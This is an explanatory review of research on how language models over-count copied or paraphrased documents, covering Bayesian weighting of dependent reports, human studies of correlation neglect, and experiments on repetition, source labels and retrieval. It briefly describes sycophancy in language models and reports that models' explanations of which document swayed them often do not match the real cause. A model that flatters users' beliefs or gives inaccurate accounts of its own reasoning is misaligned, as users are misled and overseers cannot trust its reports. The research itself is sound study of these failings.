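# How language models weigh the number of sources they read: repetition, sycophancy and misplaced confidence

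## Reports, sources and copies: the background

A language model that answers a question from several documents has to decide how much weight to give their agreement. Ten web pages that match are strong evidence if ten people checked the facts, but if nine of the pages copied the tenth, all ten are only about as strong as the tenth alone. Engineers call the mistake of treating copies as independent sources "double counting". It has become a practical problem for language models because search assistants now fetch web pages and write a single answer from them.

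In 2013 the Associated Press (AP), an agency whose stories other outlets reprint, wrongly reported that Terry McAuliffe, then a candidate for governor of Virginia, had allegedly lied to a federal official. According to TheWrap's *Associated Press Retracts Erroneous Report About Terry McAuliffe*, the reporter had seen the initials "T.M." in an indictment and assumed they meant McAuliffe, whom the documents named only as an investor. AP withdrew the story after 98 minutes, but Poynter's *AP retracts story about Terry McAuliffe* reports that a few outlets still had the first version up early the next morning. Poynter (2018) explains that client sites paste wire text into their own pages, so a correction sometimes reaches only the agency's own site.

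Suppose a reader had asked a present-day search assistant about McAuliffe that morning, and its search had returned three newspaper sites with the same old text. The assistant is hypothetical, but the leftover copies were real. If it had answered "Several outlets report that he lied", it would have counted the outlets correctly but badly misrepresented the evidence, because nobody at the three newspapers had opened the indictment.

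Assistants can debunk falsehoods that circulate widely. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time in a test with 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. The AI summaries above search results did worse. A wire-service error that is only a few hours old may be harder to debunk, because there are fewer rebuttals for the search step to find.

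### Terms

A *report* is one document or message that states a claim, so the three newspaper pages are three reports. A *source* is the original observation, study or informant that a report's information comes from, which here is one reporter's reading of an indictment. A *copy* is a report that repeats an earlier one without adding information, and a reworded copy is a *paraphrase*. *Lineage* is the path from the source to the report that the model reads, in this case from the reporter to AP's Virginia wire to a newspaper's site. *Independent reports* are reports whose authors gathered their information separately, so an error in one does not by itself produce the same error in another.

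Whether two reports are independent depends on which possible error is being considered. A second reporter who read the same indictment that evening would not have inherited the first reporter's mistake about "T.M.", but she would have inherited any mistake the prosecutors made in drafting it. A report can also be partly copied and partly independent. A newspaper that reprints the wire story and adds the result of its own call to the campaign contributes some new evidence, though less than a newspaper that started from scratch. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) builds its experiments around such partly independent reports, with several reports per source and some separate chance of error in each.

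A reader can therefore *over-count*, giving several reports from one source more weight than their information warrants, or *over-discount*, giving related or independent reports less weight than they warrant. A *count-once instruction* is a prompt that tells the model to count each source only once. It guards against over-counting but may cause over-discounting when the later reports add information.

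*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) distinguishes four properties that are often confused: similar wording, one report deriving from another, separate gathering of information, and truth. Readers can see only the similar wording on the page, and it is a poor guide to the other three. Two unrelated articles can match because both carry the same paywall notice, while a thorough paraphrase can share almost no phrases with its original. Even when no outlet copied another, they may not have gathered information separately. They can agree in advance to publish the same falsehood, each in its own words, which Metales and colleagues call collusion.

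Whether a report is true is a separate question from how many independent sources it has. If "T.M." had really been McAuliffe, the reprints would have been true but would still have amounted to one source. Several reporters who work independently can also all be wrong. These distinctions matter in ordinary news. In a sample of 200,000 English-language articles, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet.

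### How reports reach a model, and what can go wrong there

Most search assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). When a user asks a question, the software searches the web or a private collection for relevant passages. It adds the most relevant ones to the model's input along with the question, and the model writes its answer from that text.

Unless the operator filters duplicates, such a search will tend to return copies together, because pages with the same text match the question equally well. The model receives the words of each passage and often the name of the outlet, but usually not a record of where the text originally came from. A reprint may keep the agency credit, but client papers may cut it along with other lines. Shao and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when several AI agents pool their conclusions and when one agent consults its stored notes,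 because in both cases many texts can come from one source.

Experimenters often simplify the task by using the model as a *judge*, showing it some reports and asking whether a claim is true. Some also ask how sure it is, which lets them check its *calibration*, or how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred claims is well calibrated on them if about eighty are true. Suppose a wire service's stories of a certain kind are right 80% of the time, and a model reads each story in five reprints. Its confidence should stay near 80%. If it treats the reprints as five separate confirmations, its confidence will rise towards certainty, but its answers will still be right only 80% of the time.

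Researchers often measure such shifts in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. Even odds give 0, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 2.2. The scale is convenient because the contributions of independent reports add up, so someone who counts a report twice shifts their estimate twice as far as the report warrants.

Over-counting resembles two better-known failings of language models. *Sycophancy* is shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants, without evidence that warrants it. *Conformity* is shifting an answer towards what a group of other speakers or agents says. In the McAuliffe case, a sycophantic model comes to accept that he lied because the user is sure of it, a conforming model because five other agents have said so, and an over-counting model because five pages carry the AP text.

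Over-counting and sycophancy are errors by definition, but conformity is not, because the other agents may know something the model does not. If all five agents read the same wire story, though, a model that gives each of them full weight is both conforming and over-counting. Experiments are needed to determine whether one underlying weakness produces all three.

### What people do with repeated reports

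Psychologists and economists studied this problem in people before anyone tested it in language models. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments, each with 240 American adults. In the basic design, some participants read four articles in favour of a claim and one against it, and each article cited a different expert. Others read the same set, except that all four favourable articles cited the same expert. A comparison group read one article on each side. Everyone rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100. The table shows how far average agreement exceeded the comparison group's.

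| Material | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, with a question about the sources before the rating | 14 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, only participants who had called separate sources more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News articles on a bear at a high school | 23 | 4 |

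In the first three experiments, the shared source had almost as much effect as four separate ones, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Inattention does not explain this, since participants could identify the experts they had read about at well above chance. In the first experiment, people who read four articles had also read more than people who read one, but the effect remained when Yousif and colleagues used student essays and put the same six facts into every favourable one.

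The fourth row is weaker evidence than it looks. Half of the participants in that experiment had said beforehand that articles with separate sources were more believable. Among them, the six-point gap was again not significant, but the comparison included only 79 people and could easily have missed a real difference. In the third experiment, the shared source also came out lower than separate sources once the researchers dropped the most extreme ratings. It is therefore safer to conclude that people discount a shared source far too little than that they do not discount it at all.

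The participants may have had a good reason to give the repetition some weight. If four journalists all go to the same economist, perhaps she is the best one to ask. Yousif and colleagues acknowledge this and chose students as authors partly to weaken the objection, though they concede that students may also pick the most persuasive expert. In the bear case, where the claim was something that one pupil either saw or did not see, four articles quoting the same pupil added only four points. So people do not simply count articles, and they seem to discount repetition best when they can easily picture how the witness came to know.

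The forecast about Japan's economy has no correct rating, so these experiments cannot show how large the error is. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) avoided this problem with a guessing game. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned money for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw the four estimates directly. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. Enke and Zimmermann compare computer A to a press agency on which several newspapers partly rely. In the terms used here, the three averages share a source but are not pure copies, since each also includes another computer's estimate.

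In one round the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where each of the last three was an average with A's 12. A participant who undoes the averaging recovers the original estimates and gets 7.75 again. Averaging the four messages at face value gives about 9.9, because all four include A's high estimate. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed in the predicted direction in nine of ten rounds, even though every participant had gone through detailed instructions and passed a quiz on how the messages were produced.

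Enke and Zimmermann's appendix reports scores on a scale from 0 (full correction for the shared source) to 1 (no correction). In the basic version, the median participant scored 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with separate ones. Most people corrected either almost fully or hardly at all, so 0.68 was not a typical score. Tripling the payment made participants take longer but did not reduce the error.

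The error disappeared with only two computers and one averaged message, though that version was very easy because the averaged message was itself the right answer. The error returned when Enke and Zimmermann kept the two computers and added more messages, which required no extra arithmetic. It shrank when participants worked through both kinds of round and so had reason to notice the difference. Most people could do the arithmetic, so the main obstacle was spotting the overlap and seeing what to do about it.

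Computer A's estimates were as likely to be too high as too low, so people who over-counted them were right on average across many rounds. In each round, though, their own estimates moved too far towards A's. This matters for calibration because over-counting makes beliefs depend too much on whichever source has the most copies, even when it doesn't push them towards falsehood in general.

Later work has qualified the first of these findings. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, suspected that four articles were too few to show a difference. They showed people mock social media posts about genetically modified crops, starting with one post on each side and then adding nine more on one side, three at a time. Some participants saw a new expert cited in every post, while others saw the same expert cited each time, in new wording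 and from a different news outlet. After the first three additions, confidence had risen about equally in both groups. After that, it kept rising in the group that saw new experts but levelled off in the other. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, showed the same pattern.

Both experiments used a single topic on which few people hold firm views. The levelling-off may also be partly due to weariness with repetition, which can weaken a message's effect whoever its source is. The early rise persisted, and the repeated expert had already gained as much from the first few posts as several separate experts had.

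People also differ a good deal from one another. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025) had 78 American adults judge 60 real-world claims each. Most were insensitive to whether the people who agreed had relied on the same sources. Connor Desai and colleagues report that only 23% of the participants in that study consistently preferred independent agreement.

Shao and colleagues cite this human research as one reason for giving language models count-once instructions. It is a sensible starting point, but a model could be better or worse than people at this, or err in a different direction. Experiments on the models themselves need to answer three questions. The first is whether the number of reports changes the model's answer at all, which can be tested by adding copies. The second is whether the model discounts copies, which requires comparing copies with independent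 reports of the same claim. The third is whether the model's confidence is right. A model can discount copies too little or too much, so testing this requires a task, like the container game, in which the experimenter can work out how confident a careful reader should be.

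## Theory: how much a repeated report should change a belief

### Independent reports and exact copies

In a simple enough case, Bayes' rule determines exactly how confident a reader should be. Suppose a reader initially thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false. She then reads a report that supports it. The report's author gets claims of this kind right 65% of the time, whether they are true or false, so the report's reliability, r, is 0.65.

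The reader multiplies her odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Her odds go from even to 1.86 to 1, which is a probability of 0.65. On the log-odds scale the multiplication becomes an addition:

log-odds after the report = log-odds before it + ln(r/(1 − r))

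The last term is logit(r), which is about 0.62 for r = 0.65. A report against the claim subtracts the same amount, so one report on each side leaves the reader's belief unchanged.

Over-counting can start with the second report. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of that report if the claim is true and the first report has appeared, divided by its probability if the claim is false and the first report has appeared. If the two reports are independent, the first makes no difference and the ratio is again 1.86. Three independent reports that agree therefore bring the odds to 1.86 cubed, or about 6.4 to 1, a probability of 0.865.

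An exact copy repeats the first report whether or not the claim is true, so both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and the copy adds ln(1) = 0 to the log-odds. The reader's belief should stay at 0.65 whether she sees three copies or ten. If she mistakes ten copies for ten independent reports, her belief rises to 0.998. She expects to be wrong in about 2 of every 1,000 such cases but is wrong in 350.

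### Reports that share part of their error

Many reports from one source fall between these two extremes, because each author can introduce mistakes of their own or correct someone else's. The best-known formula for this middle ground applies to numerical estimates, such as the size of a crowd. Suppose each of k reports misses the truth by a normally distributed error, all the errors have the same variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The average of the k reports then has variance v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The average of n independent reports would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of sources*:

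n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Shao and colleagues credit this result to Clemen and Winkler (1985). The k reports count in full when ρ = 0 and as a single report when ρ = 1. With ρ = 0.3, three reports are worth about 1.9 independent ones, ten are worth 2.7 and a hundred are worth 3.3. Further reports add little, because n cannot exceed 1/ρ. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for panels of experts who give probabilities.

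Language models that act as judges can also share errors in this way. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes a test by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families decided how one sentence bears on another. Their nine votes held about as much information as two independent votes. In the formula above, this corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44, but that is a rough estimate because votes do not have normally distributed errors.

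For claims that are either true or false, Shao and colleagues calculate the weights exactly. In their model, each source has its own reading of the fact, which is right with a certain probability. Each report passes on that reading but sometimes flips it by mistake, independently of the other reports. They adjust the two error rates together to vary the dependence between reports while keeping any single report 65% reliable. They define dependence as the correlation between whether one report from a source is correct and whether another from the same source is.

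The table gives the weights for three agreeing reports from one source, in units of one independent report. The last column converts the total into a probability for a reader who began at even odds.

| Dependence | Accuracy of the source's reading | Second report adds | Third report adds | Weight of all three | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3 | 0.865 |
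| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 |

The three reports in the top row share a source but still count in full, because the source is never wrong and the people passing on its reading err separately. A shared source reduces the weight of its reports only to the extent that its errors can make them all wrong at once.

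The second column also shows why the third report adds so little in the middle rows. No matter how many reports a reader collects from one source, she can learn only what that source's reading was. At a dependence of 0.3, the reading is right 75% of the time, so her belief should never exceed 0.75, and three agreeing reports already bring it to 0.74.

The formula for numerical estimates is a fair approximation for true-or-false claims when there are few reports. With ρ = 0.3, it gives three reports a weight of 1.875, compared with the exact 1.702. As the number of reports grows, its weight approaches 3.3, while the weight in the yes-or-no model levels off at about 1.8. An engineer who uses the formula for true-or-false claims will therefore still over-count, though much less than one who ignores the shared source.

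If a source's three reports split two to one, they should change a belief exactly as much as a single report for the majority side, because the other two reports cancel out. This holds however strongly the reports depend on each other.

No simple counting rule is correct at every level of dependence in the table. Shao and colleagues calculated the average squared error of several rules, measured against the correct probability, for two sources with three reports each. Counting every report in full is exact at a dependence of 0 but has an error of 0.0296 at 1. Counting only the first report from each source is exact at 1 but has an error of 0.0447 at 0. The second rule becomes more accurate than the first somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

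A third rule takes the majority view among each source's reports and counts it once. At a dependence of 0.3, its error is 0.0052, compared with 0.0092 for counting every report and 0.0235 for counting only each source's first report. Counting each source once can therefore work well or badly, depending on whether the reader uses the source's later reports to work out what it found. These errors are for the rules themselves; the language models that Shao and colleagues tested differed widely in how close they came to the exact weights.

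### More reports from the same evidence

In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, applies the idea to evidence. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports a system already has, and Z a new report. Bara calls Z an *epistemic Sybil extension* if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R. An exact copy meets the definition, and so does a long new article that only rearranges what R contains. A system has *epistemic Sybil resistance* if adding such a report never changes its answer.

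The definition allows a system to learn from a source's later reports. Bara shows that all the reports derived from one piece of evidence, taken together, can never contain more information about the fact than the evidence itself does. But if the first report captured only part of that information, a second can add to it.

A language model asked only to reword a report may correct it using what it learned in training, and the paraphrase then contains information that the original lacked. To rule this out, Bara ran his experiment on fictional companies that no model could know about.

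In the experiment, a small language model read short memos about a company's quarterly revenue. Each memo gave one division's revenue directly and the others in relation to earlier figures, so the model had to calculate the total. The memo's figures also differed somewhat from the company's true revenue, and rereading could not reveal by how much. The model read the same memo up to 32 times, and Bara combined its estimates with a formula that treated every reading as independent.

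The formula produced a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it in 94.0% of 300 fictional cases with one reading of the memo, but in only 26.3% with 32 readings of the same memo, because each extra reading narrowed the range without bringing its centre much closer to the true figure.

Bara then fixed the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of separate memos behind them. With one memo, the range contained the truth in 40.0% of cases. With sixteen, it did so in 92.7%, the same rate as a formula that took shared memos into account. The error therefore came from treating reports on one memo as separate evidence, not from the number of reports. Because a formula combined the reports, the experiment shows how badly a system's confidence goes wrong if it over-counts, but not whether language models do so.

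A second result matters for systems in which several agents read the same page. Bara's first correction accounted for the shared memo but assumed that the model's errors were independent from one reading to the next. With this correction, the range still contained the truth in as few as 85.0% of cases. The model tended to repeat its mistakes, with a correlation of about 0.72 between its errors on the same memo. Also accounting for this correlation brought the figure back to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to test the second correction only after seeing that the first was inadequate, though he estimated the correlation from separate data.

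With his estimates, the formula for the effective number of sources makes 32 readings of one memo worth about 1.2 independent reports. That number comes from one small model on one artificial task. A better model would repeat fewer mistakes of its own across readings, but averaging those readings could never remove the errors in the memo itself.

### Why the text may not reveal the lineage

All these corrections require the reader to know which reports share a source. Bara's main theorem limits how accurate her confidence can be if she doesn't know this. Suppose two reports agree, and she knows only that each is 65% reliable. Her confidence should be 0.65 if the second report is a copy of the first, and 0.775 if the two are independent. The reports can look the same in both cases, so any single confidence level is wrong in at least one of them. A confidence of about 0.71 is off by about 0.06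 in either case, and Bara proves that no rule can guarantee a smaller error.

If half of all such second reports are copies, a reader can still choose a confidence that is right on average. Copies always agree with the original, while independent reports of this reliability agree only about 55% of the time. So when two reports agree, the second is a copy about 65% of the time, and the correct confidence is 0.69. A reader who always answers 0.69 for agreeing pairs will be well calibrated over many of them, but too confident about the copied ones and not confident enough about the independent ones.

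Her compromise depends on knowing how common copying is. The rate for news in general may mislead her, because a search tends to return copies together.

In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) prove a more general version of this limit. A rule that reads only the text can sort reports correctly by source in every case if, and only if, identical text never arises from different lineages. This is because a fixed rule gives the same output for the same input, so if two different lineages lead to identical pages, the rule must sort both the same way and will be wrong about one of them.

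Two newspapers might each print the sentence "The mayor resigned on Tuesday" because both copied the town hall's press release, or because each sent a reporter to the meeting. Even a better model could not tell from the sentence alone which had happened. Liu and colleagues also point out that two sources may share an origin for one claim but not for another. Two reporters covering a storm may take the wind speed from the same weather station but count the damaged houses independently.

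In practice, the text often contains clues that reports share a source, such as an agency credit or a shared mistake. Several reporters are unlikely to have independently turned "T.M." into McAuliffe. Similar wording in general is a much less reliable clue. Bara tested it with sets of four reports, based either on one memo or on four. He replaced the explanation in each report with a prepared text, in either similar or different wording, and ran a program that grouped the reports by how similar their explanations were.

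Changing the wording changed the number of groups the program found by 1.4 on average, while going from one memo to four changed it by only 0.04. Bara also tried every threshold for calling two texts similar. At each one, the program either merged at least 85% of the pairs from different memos or split at least 85% of the pairs from the same memo. Because he chose the texts to make wording and lineage conflict, this stress test does not measure how often such a program fails on ordinary news.

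Information about lineage often has to come from outside the text. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) observed that existing research on data lineage assumed users or applications had already provided the lineage. The two-source rule in newsrooms counts independent sources, not publications, as Metales and colleagues note. An editor can apply this rule because she can ask a reporter whom he spoke to, but a model with three pages in its input cannot apply it unless the system lets it search further.

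Even a complete record of who copied whom would not show every way that sources depend on each other. For example, two surveys with no data in common can both be wrong because they sampled the same unrepresentative population.

### When a reprint is evidence

The rule that a copy adds nothing assumes that the outlet would have reprinted the story whether or not it was true. Philosophers have disputed a similar assumption about experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that a novice should not simply count how many experts take each side. He relied on the principle, roughly, that an opinion adds no further support if it depends on someone else's. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting is often a bad idea but argues that this principle is not true in general, and that this also affects how people should treat rumours.

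For a reader who has already seen the original story, a reprint should change the log odds that the story is true by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability that the outlet reprints the story if it is true, divided by the probability that it does so if the story is false. If the outlet is equally likely to reprint the story either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader's confidence should not change. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* describes such sources as "randomizers".

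Suppose an outlet checks one wire story in ten before reprinting it, and a check stops half of the false stories and none of the true ones. A false story is 5% less likely to be reprinted than a true one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.95, which adds about 0.05 to the log-odds, a twelfth of what an independent report would add. One reprint raises the reader's belief from 0.65 to 0.66. If the outlets check separately, nine reprints raise it to 0.75, while nine further independent reports would raise it to 0.998.

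Reprints by more careful outlets can add much more evidence. If half of the outlets check and a check catches 80% of false stories, a reprint provides about four-fifths as much evidence as an independent report. In principle there is no upper limit, because a reprint by an outlet that always checked and never missed an error would prove the story true. These figures only illustrate the scale, since how often outlets check wire stories has to be measured. The old McAuliffe text that stayed online after AP had withdrawn it must add almost no evidence.

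The increment also shrinks if the checks overlap, as when nine outlets all phone the same press officer. Outlets that received the story but didn't reprint it are evidence against it. In the example with light checking, if outlets reprint half of the true stories they receive, each outlet that leaves the story out lowers the odds by almost as much as each reprint raises them. A reader who sees only search results won't know about these outlets.

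Reprints can be evidence against a claim. Outlets may favour startling stories, and if they are 10% more likely to reprint a startling story when it is false than when it is true, a single reprint should lower her confidence from 0.65 to about 0.63.

The four journalists who all consult the same economist are a different case, because their choice of her is evidence about how reliable she is. If it raises the reader's estimate of her reliability from 0.65 to 0.75, the reader should give the forecast a probability of 0.75. The reader should not then count the other three journalists' articles as additional independent reports, each with a reliability of 0.75.

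This affects how to read experiments in which a researcher pastes the same text into a prompt several times. The researcher does this whether or not the claim is true, so the extra copies carry no information. But the prompt may not show where the copies came from, and if they look like reprints by different outlets, a slight rise in the model's confidence could be reasonable. For reports that are 65% reliable, a rise as large as that from independent reports would be reasonable only if each outlet's checks stopped nearly half of the false stories it would otherwise have reprinted.

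## Experiments that repeat one side of a disagreement

Researchers can test whether the number of reports affects a model's answer by giving it documents that disagree, then adding more documents to one side. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on factual questions with a mixture of true, misleading and irrelevant passages. The models tended to adopt whichever answer appeared more often, which the paper calls the "majority rule". But the questions were about real facts, and the models also favoured passages that matched what they had learned in training. The rule also doesn't establish whether copies of one account influence a model as much as the same number of separate accounts.

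Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, asked models contested questions, mainly with one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no". That design shows which kinds of text influence a model's answer, but not how the answer changes when one side has more texts. Later experiments used larger groups of documents and made-up facts that no model could have learned in training, and they distinguished repeating a document from adding a second source.

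### One extra copy against a more trusted source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed models two tables about the same invented person, building or product. The tables were identical except for one entry. For example, one might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987, and the model had to choose between them. They made 7,440 such pairs from 373 invented entities and showed each pair in both orders, because a table's position affects many models' choices.

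The researchers put the name of an invented source above each table. The source could be a government office such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, a newspaper, a private person, or a social media user such as @GrantedMortal7505. In this experiment, "source" means whoever the label names, whether or not the information originated there. They then measured how much the labels changed the probability of each answer.

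All 13 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and ranged in size from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All of them favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. Government offices ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, with private people and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

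Schuster and colleagues then tested disagreements between a government office and social media users, strengthening the social media side in three ways. The table shows how much each method changed the models' preference on average.

| What the model saw on the social media side | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, under the same user's name | 30.0 |
| The same table twice, under two users' names | 33.9 |
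| One table, with both users' names above it | 6.2 |

A single extra copy made all 13 models favour the social media answer. Printing the table again added 30 points, while the second user's name added only about 4 when the table appeared twice and about 6 when it appeared once. When the same name stood above both tables, it was clear from the prompt that the second was a repeat, so it should have changed the result very little or not at all.

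Repeating a table could reverse the ranking of sources partly because the ranking was weak in some models. Gemma-3-4B initially preferred the government office to a social media user by only 3.4 points, and repeating the user's table moved the preference 33.2 points the other way. The same model's preference for a government office over a table with no source was much stronger, at 29.6 points, but repetition had an even larger effect, at 45.9 points.

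Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This reduced the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking. Retraining a small model worked better than these instructions.

The task probably makes repetition look more powerful than it would be in ordinary use. A model given two equally plausible dates and no other evidence has little basis for choosing except the labels and the number of tables. The models also had to answer immediately, and a model that reasons first might notice the duplicate. All 13 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

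### Paraphrases against different arguments

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested models on real web pages. A language model wrote contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. For each one, Naphade searched Google for the claim and its opposite, had language models label which side each page took, and kept the question only if each side had at least one page. The dataset, GroupQA, contains 1,635 questions and 15,058 documents, split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". The tested models saw the most relevant paragraph from each document, without the document's web address or date.

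In the main comparison, Naphade recorded a model's answer without any documents, then supplied up to ten documents that all opposed it. These were either different documents or paraphrases of a single one. The last two columns of the table give the average number of documents needed to change an answer, counting only the answers that changed.

| Model | Answers reversed by different documents | Answers reversed by paraphrases | Different documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
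|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than different documents did in all four models, but it took more of them to do so. In Llama-3.1-70B, different documents were more effective when there were only one or two, and paraphrases became more effective as the number grew. Naphade compares this with the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before.

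The size of the difference is uncertain. Naphade averaged the results over 200 questions, and a rough calculation that treats the two conditions as separate samples suggests that the gaps for Llama and Qwen could be due to chance. The average question also has fewer than five documents on each side, whereas a language model can produce ten paraphrases of anything. If the paraphrase condition included a large number of texts more often, it had more opportunities to change an answer.

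A safer conclusion is that rewordings of one document persuaded the models about as much as several different documents did. Treating the two alike would still be a serious error if the different documents contained separate evidence. Yousif and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of their experiments on people.

All the documents in this comparison disagreed with the model's original answer. Naphade also ran a version that began with one document for "yes" and one for "no", then added more to one side. The models needed more documents to change their answers in this version, and paraphrases became less effective. In Llama-3.1-70B, different documents became more effective than paraphrases, though in some smaller models paraphrases still did better in certain cases. Paraphrases therefore seem to influence a model less when the input includes an opposing document, though they still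 have some effect.

When the evidence was balanced, models were also more likely to keep their original answer if the document supporting it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B the difference was 3.5 percentage points, which is small compared with the effects of adding documents.

#### Do larger models resist?

Naphade reports that larger models change their answers less in response to documents. Across ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the average shift in the probability of "yes" falls from 0.18 for the smallest models to about 0.12 for the largest, based on a fitted curve. Size explains slightly less than half of the variation between the models.

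The paper also reports a much wider gap between models, with a shift of 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B. These figures are hard to reconcile with the curve, which predicts about 0.15 and 0.12. They nearly match the change in each model's average probability of "yes", which may understate how much individual answers moved because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. When every document opposed its original answer, the large Llama model reversed 62.9% of its answers, close to the 67.6% for the small DeepSeek model.

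Jin and colleagues had seen something similar in older models. On one set of questions, the smallest model almost never stuck to a wrong answer from memory after reading correct passages, but ChatGPT did so about half the time. Both results concern how firmly a model holds to its own answer. A model that generally resists outside evidence can still fail to tell copies from separate documents when it does change its mind.

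#### Explanations that do not match the cause

If a model could report which documents had influenced it, a user could check whether they were copies. Naphade tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could do this by asking it which document would change its answer most if removed, then removing each document in turn and measuring the change. The model named the right document for only 26% of 200 questions. Each question had about nine documents, so guessing would be right somewhat more often than one time in nine. The model's explanations were therefore better than guesses, but usually wrong.

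When Wan and colleagues asked models directly whether a paragraph was persuasive, the answers had little to do with which paragraphs won. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the reply agreed with the models' behaviour and showed an even stronger preference, while in 38 it pointed the opposite way. A model's general opinion of government offices is therefore a better guide to its behaviour than its account of what decided a particular answer, though neither is reliable enough to reveal over-counting.

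Naphade also asked models to reason step by step after they had given an answer, which changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. This shows that reasoning afterwards rarely led to a correction, but it is weaker evidence about models that reason before they answer.

### Why copies did not help models find an answer

An experiment by Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, appears to point in the opposite direction. They asked four models short factual questions about invented events and supplied one to five documents, each with enough information for GPT-4o to answer correctly. The documents were exact copies, paraphrases of one document, or documents from different genres (news, social media, corporate material, encyclopedia entries and blogs). None supported a rival answer. Without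 documents, the models answered only 2% to 4% of the questions correctly.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column comes from a larger set of questions, about 550 of which had an encyclopedia entry as the only document, so comparisons with the other columns are approximate.

| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres | One encyclopedia entry |
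|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 | 84.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 | 82.4 |

Five copies of a document did no better than one, and in the 3-billion-parameter Llama they did slightly worse. Paraphrases helped only the smallest model, by about 3 points. Documents from five genres raised the share of correct answers by 11.9 to 24.7 percentage points compared with five copies.

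Ross and colleagues attribute this gain to diversity of genre. They repeated the test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 252 questions whose documents did not contain the wording of the answer. Accuracy still rose from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five genres, but only to 42.9% with five copies. So the gain did not depend on a document stating the answer in the expected words.

The encyclopedia results suggest that much of the gain arises simply because a varied set gives a model several chances to find one document from which it can extract the answer. A set of five genres always includes an encyclopedia entry, and a single entry did nearly as well as all five documents together in the two middle-sized models, and slightly better in Gemma-3-12B. Social media posts were the hardest to use, with 53% correct across the four models, compared with 80% for encyclopedia entries. Removing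 documents that contain the exact wording does not make the remaining ones equally easy to read.

The gain could then arise without the model treating the five documents as five separate pieces of evidence. It might use the one that is easiest to read and ignore the rest. Similarly, a clearer account can help a newspaper reader who can't follow a technical report, even if both come from the same laboratory.

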